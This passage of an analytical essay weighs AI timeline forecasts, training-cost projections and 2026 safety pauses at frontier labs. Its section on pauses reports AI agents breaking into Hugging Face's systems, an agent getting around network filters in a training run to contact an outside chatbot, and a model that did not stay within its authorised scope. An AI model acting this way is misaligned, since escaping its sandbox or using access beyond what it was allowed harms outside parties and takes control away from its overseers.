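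By one estimate, progress at Anthropic was already 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Among the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

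These dates depend heavily on one report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations. Infobae reported that METR thinks the benchmark index behind its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

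Their earlier forecasts also moved a long way in both directions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* puts Eli Lifland's median for AGI at 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. These revisions are as large as the delays that most funding scenarios would cause.

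Other forecasters read the same evidence more cautiously. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless companies or governments slow development.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every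 mainly non-physical occupation. These dates leave out the 20% chance of no AGI this century, so the overall median is later. The survey took place before METR's report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's | Median 2050 |
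| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Todd | October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | 40% within a few years, 70% before 2036 |
| Lifland, Halstead and co-authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
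| Lifland, Halstead and co-authors | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since an automated coder could exist for years before AI outperforms nearly every lawyer, doctor and manager at desk work. But the event in the last row is at least as demanding as the expert panel's, and the dates are still more than 20 years apart. That difference reflects a real disagreement, mostly about whether AI will start to speed up its own development.

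In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His reasons include the amount of compute that reinforcement learning needs. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites his calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year and a million new data centres. Todd accepts part of this reasoning, because reinforcement learning now takes most training compute and can no longer grow faster than the total.

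Ord could therefore be right about 2027 even if funding holds up, because laboratories have already used a one-time gain. METR's measurements up to November showed no slowdown. If time horizons are still doubling about every four months at the end of 2027, Ord's forecast will have been wrong. A clear slowdown would be equally strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast.

### Earlier predictions of a cost wall

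Others predicted before Nesov that training would soon become unaffordable. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University started from the finding that the compute used to train record-setting models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. They calculated that at this rate the largest training run would cost more than US GDP before the end of the 2020s. They concluded that the trend could not continue and that more compute alone could not sustain another decade of AI progress.

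The trend did break. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold a year, but frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Had the old trend continued from GPT-4, Grok 4 would have taken about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 12 times what Epoch AI estimates xAI used. The slower growth was still enough for very large improvements, and budgets kept rising. Lohn and Musser were right about the trend they tested, but their paper was not a sound reason to expect progress to stall soon.

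In 2023, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, gave a later date. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reports his warning that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. Heim added that a developer would need very good results to justify spending even 1% of GDP. It is too early to judge his prediction, but costs so far are consistent with it. If the largest training run of 2026 cost $2 billion and costs grew 3.5-fold a year, they would exceed US GDP in about 2034. At the 2.4-fold rate that Cottier and colleagues found for earlier models, this would happen in about 2037.

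Meyer also reports a projection by Epoch AI that the most expensive model would cost $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, the institute's director, called it a naive extrapolation. If costs triple each year, the projection is still plausible for runs that cost $2 billion in 2026, since they would reach about $160 billion by 2030. If runs cost $500 million in 2026, the 2030 figure would be only about $40 billion.

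Errors in the other direction have been just as large. In 2023 Dario Amodei suggested there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. GPT-4.5, the best-documented large training run of early 2025, cost about a twentieth of that.

According to an argument that circulated in 2024, the number of chips in the largest training runs after GPT-5 would grow less than twofold per year, because the sites needed to power larger runs would take years to build. Large data centres then drew around 100 megawatts. GPT-5 would need perhaps 250, and a successor with ten times as many chips would need 2.5 gigawatts at a site that did not yet exist.

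The prediction came true in that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but this was because OpenAI had shifted its effort to reasoning, not because it was short of power. The argument about construction proved wrong, because by November 2026 the New Carlisle site had more than a gigawatt for computing hardware alone, and developers had also learned to train across several sites.

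This record is a reason to distrust the exact year in any such forecast. Lohn and Musser, Heim, and Nesov all correctly showed that a growth rate could not last, but spending that looked absurd in one year became routine a few years later because revenue from the models had justified it. One important difference now is that AI has almost no room left to grow by taking a larger share of the world's advanced chip production, as it could when its share was small.

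### Pauses for safety

In the summer and autumn of 2026, laboratories also paused some training by choice. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

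OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. On 20 September, an agent got around the network filters in a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, news reports said OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

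Up to early December, these pauses had probably delayed OpenAI more than funding constraints had. They stopped important training for weeks, while tighter credit had made computing capacity more expensive but had not clearly deprived any leading lab of it. The effect on Anthropic is less clear. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, so its main work evidently continued.

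A pause should delay a laboratory by no more than the length of the pause, because chips keep arriving and the laboratory restarts with more compute than it had before. A funding shortage can cause a longer delay because it reduces the compute that arrives. If a laboratory that planned to quadruple its compute in a year only doubles it, it ends the year six months behind, and it falls further behind each year the shortage lasts. A few weeks of pauses would cause a much smaller delay, though they would matter more if they frightened investors or kept profitable models off the market. In the illustrative example, losing one full year of fast growth before 2030 and never recovering it would move the median from 2047 to 2050.

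A coordinated slowdown could last much longer. In September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Two months later Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued for slowing immediately (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research.

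Support for a slowdown had not yet led to one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR, working inside Anthropic, was finding that the company's pace of AI development had roughly doubled.

Whether safety or money is the more important limit depends on which forecast is right. If a superhuman AI researcher is possible in 2027, a credit squeeze would come too late to prevent it, because laboratories have already arranged much of the compute they will use that year. Only a deliberate decision to slow down would prevent it. If AGI is more than 20 years away, as the expert panel's median suggests, the pauses of 2026 will have little effect on when it arrives, which will depend heavily on how fast compute grows after 2030.
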